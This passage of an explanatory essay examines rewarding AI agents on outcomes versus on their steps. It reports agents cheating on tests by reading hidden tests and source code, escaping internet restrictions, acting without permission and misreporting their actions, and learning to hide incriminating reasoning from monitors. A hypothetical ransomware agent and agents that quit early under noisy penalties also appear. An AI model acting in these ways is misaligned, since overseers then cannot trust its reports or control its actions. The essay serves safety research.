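Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. A judge who looked only at the bishop's detour might well have called it a waste of time.

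The results are encouraging, but four people and about a hundred answers are too few for firm conclusions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. There was no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. The grandmasters called many of AlphaZero's ideas clever or very nice, but they knew that a much stronger player had chosen them, so their praise is weak evidence that they would have approved the same moves from an unknown source.

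### Strange moves and imperfect rewards

People can learn from strange moves in Go and chess because the players want to win, so a move that wins more games is good whether or not anybody understands it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is why move 37 was good, and that the reasoning fails when the reward is only a proxy for what people want. A strategy that nobody understands but earns a high reward may then be a real discovery, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation in which the reward was wrong. They warn that people cannot reliably tell which has happened.

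Even in Go, somebody had to specify the outcome. The usual human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their territory's boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a version that a computer can always apply. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the video game StarCraft, people may also assume a limit on how many actions a player makes per minute. A program that won by exceeding this limit would satisfy the written rule for winning but not the intended one.

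They imagine a worse mismatch in an agent trained to make a profit by using a computer. The agent discovers that ransomware earns money, then learns to compress the malicious code so that a scanner does not detect it. An overseer might see rising profits and a file that nobody can read. An overseer who took the profits as proof of a brilliant new method, as one rightly takes wins in Go, would reward the agent for committing a crime.

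Whether a limit on unfamiliar strategies is worth its cost depends on how often they are good and how much harm the others do. Suppose a strategy that nobody understands is good with probability q, bringing a gain G, and otherwise does harm H. Allowing it is better on average only if

qG > (1 − q)H.

If the reward is exactly what people want, a strategy that reliably raises it is good, so q is 1 and a ban can only lose G. If q is 0.9 but the harm would be 20 times the gain, the left side is 0.9G and the right side is 2G, so the ban is better even though nine in ten such strategies are good.

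An imperfect reward also makes it riskier for judges to learn from the policy. Go professionals could revise their opinion of unfamiliar moves because those moves won real games. Judges who revised their opinions whenever a strategy earned a high proxy reward could come to approve strategies that exploit flaws in the reward, along with genuine discoveries. Their labels would then repeat the errors they were supposed to catch.

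## Software agents that complete a task by forbidden means

Farquhar and colleagues imagined an agent that turns to ransomware, but real agents that write software already complete tasks in ways their instructions forbid. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's score varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

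### One evaluation with three scores

METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which it estimates by comparing the model's results with the time a skilled person needs for each task. A model with a horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The figure does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

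An attempt counts as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
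| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row.

A made-up example shows how a minority of attempts can have such a large effect.

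| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 20% | 35% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, and reaches 50% at about 11 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates at the two task lengths are 75% and 65%, so the 50% point lies beyond the longest task, and extending the line puts it at 128 hours. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the 50% point is a little under 30 hours. METR fits a curve to many tasks rather than a line to two points, but its figure of over 270 hours is also far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

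Discarding the cheating attempts caused a different problem for METR, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Discarding them can also bias the estimate if a model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve honestly.

How to score a cheating attempt depends on what the score is for. A user who has forbidden a method wants to know how often the model does the job without it, so the attempt counts as a failure. Someone estimating the model's ability might object that it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR judged ability from other evidence (OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend) and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

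Even the usual rule depends on how well METR can recognize cheating. Any cheating it missed counted as success, which would make the 11.3-hour figure too high. METR also believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Rules that the final state can settle

Some rules about method can be checked without labels on actions. If an agent must not change a test file, a program can compare the file with the original when the agent finishes. A breach is visible in the final state (the files and settings the agent leaves behind), so an outcome reward can take it into account.

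Other breaches leave the result unchanged.

| Rule for an agent repairing a program | Can the final state show a breach? |
|---|---|
| Do not change the test file | Yes, by comparing it with the original |
| Do not store the expected answers in the code | Usually, because they appear in the submitted code |
| Do not read the hidden solution | No, because an honest agent could have written the same repair |
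| Do not open private files | No, if opening them changes nothing |
| Ask before using an outside service | No, if the repair is the same either way |

Enforcing the last three rules requires a record of what the agent did. A program can check part of this record automatically, for instance by comparing the websites the agent visited with a list of permitted ones, but a person must first decide which sites to permit. A person would still have to decide this if the whole record counted as part of the outcome.

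Developers can also try to make a forbidden action impossible, but this works only if the barrier holds. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that in September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task during training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A chatbot may give the same answer as a permitted search, so a grader who saw only the answer would have no reason to score the two differently.

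### Permission as an independent label

Whether a step was permitted is a clear example of a label that outcomes do not determine. Suppose two managers ask an agent for last month's sales. One allows it to use the company's live database, and the other tells it to use a copy with the same figures. The agent queries the live database for both managers and returns the same correct total.

The action, the result and the success probability are the same in both cases, so any label computed from them must also be the same. But the correct labels differ, because the agent had permission in only one case. Even a judge who sees the action needs to know what the manager said to label it correctly.

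With enough training on outcomes, an agent would learn to avoid unauthorized access that is harmful on average. But the manager's instruction also covers harmless access, and the manager can change it overnight without any change in the database or the risk. The agent could learn to follow the instruction because doing so usually produces better results, but outcomes alone would not train it to comply where the forbidden route works just as well.

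A label that marks a step as forbidden records that the agent broke the manager's rule, which is true even if the rule was unwise. Results therefore can't refute the label the way they could refute an expert's prediction about a move in Go.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also criticized how it reported its work to users.

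*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Astra 6.1 was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI delayed the model even though, according to PYMNTS, it was reportedly better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorized behaviour. A test that counted only finished tasks could have favoured release, but tests that also assessed the model's conduct counted against it.

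OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer can care enough about how a model completes a task to give up a release. It is not evidence that step labels work in training, since OpenAI was judging a finished model. It also doesn't show whether training had rewarded the unauthorized actions or merely failed to discourage them. According to the Journal, OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying base model in further reinforcement learning.

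### Why stricter labels can make an agent give up

Jain told the Journal that developers must balance keeping an agent within scope against "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. This is difficult because of how often a judge makes mistakes.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and can use a forbidden route, find a permitted way around it, or stop early and hand in what it has. The agent gets 1 for finishing and loses c for each action the judge flags. The judge flags the forbidden route with probability d and wrongly flags the permitted one with probability f. The chances of success are made up.

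| Choice | Chance of success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 0.9 | 0.9 − dc |
| Permitted route | 0.8 | 0.8 − fc |
| Stop early | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forbidden route earns the most when there is no penalty. If the judge is accurate, for example with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, any penalty between 0.125 and 3 makes the permitted route the best choice.

With a poor judge, say d = 0.4 and f = 0.3, no penalty c works. The forbidden route earns the most if c is below 1, and stopping early earns the most if c is above 1. A developer who responds to violations by raising the penalty would get an agent that stops early.

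Even the accurate judge lowers measured success from 0.9 to 0.8, so here, unlike in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the alignment tax is positive.

### Labels on actions and labels on reasoning

An agent writes reasoning, called its chain of thought, before and between its actions. A developer could reward the agent for approved actions, approved reasoning or both. In 2023, part of the safety case for process supervision was that it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse.

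OpenAI now advises against using the chain of thought to set rewards in its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can teach it to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, so people can no longer rely on the reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

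The same guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environment. So OpenAI still wants training to discourage bad conduct, but wants graders to judge it without reading the model's reasoning.

This weakens, for agents, the 2023 claim that approved reasoning makes a model easier to supervise, because rewarding approved reasoning can make it less trustworthy. The objection does not affect the part of the claim about actions. Penalizing unauthorized access withholds reward from an action that outcome-based training would have rewarded, whether or not anyone reads the agent's reasoning.

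The objection also doesn't apply equally to every written step. When a model gives a reader a proof or worked solution, the reader needs it to be valid. Petrov and colleagues' experts marked such proofs without seeing the reasoning that preceded them. PRM800K's labellers marked worked solutions too, but in 2023 those solutions were also the model's chain of thought, so the labels did not separate their use as solutions for a reader from their use as reasoning.

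A penalty for an action can still depend on the agent's reasoning. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning, finds a plan to open a private file and flags the action. If the flag lowers the agent's reward, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. A grader that sees only actions avoids this problem, but it may miss a breach that depends on the agent's purpose, such as opening a permitted file to find a password.

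We have little direct evidence of how much reward it takes to make a chain of thought unreliable for monitoring. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of its training runs, and reported that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. The rule against grading reasoning is therefore a precaution against stronger or longer pressure.

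### Fewer violations or fewer visible ones

METR was somewhat reassured that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt. OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought, monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

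GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows why the warning matters. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there.

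Those findings make the number of flags harder to interpret, because a drop in flags alone could reflect either better conduct or better concealment. Suppose an older model commits 100 violations and a monitor flags 80 of them. A newer model with 40 flags may have committed 50 violations, if the monitor still catches 80%, or 100, if it now catches only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including separate tests of whether the model respects security boundaries, and its evidence that the model can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to.

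Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Models that predict ordinary text better tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

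This makes labels on actions more important, because they can be accurate even when the reasoning reveals little. Their accuracy depends on the record of those actions, so OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and checks, before deployment, how well it can monitor each model.

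OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine part of this evidence. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing claims, including claims about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. Apollo will have access to training data, model checkpoints and records of flagged behaviour. It plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence behind them.
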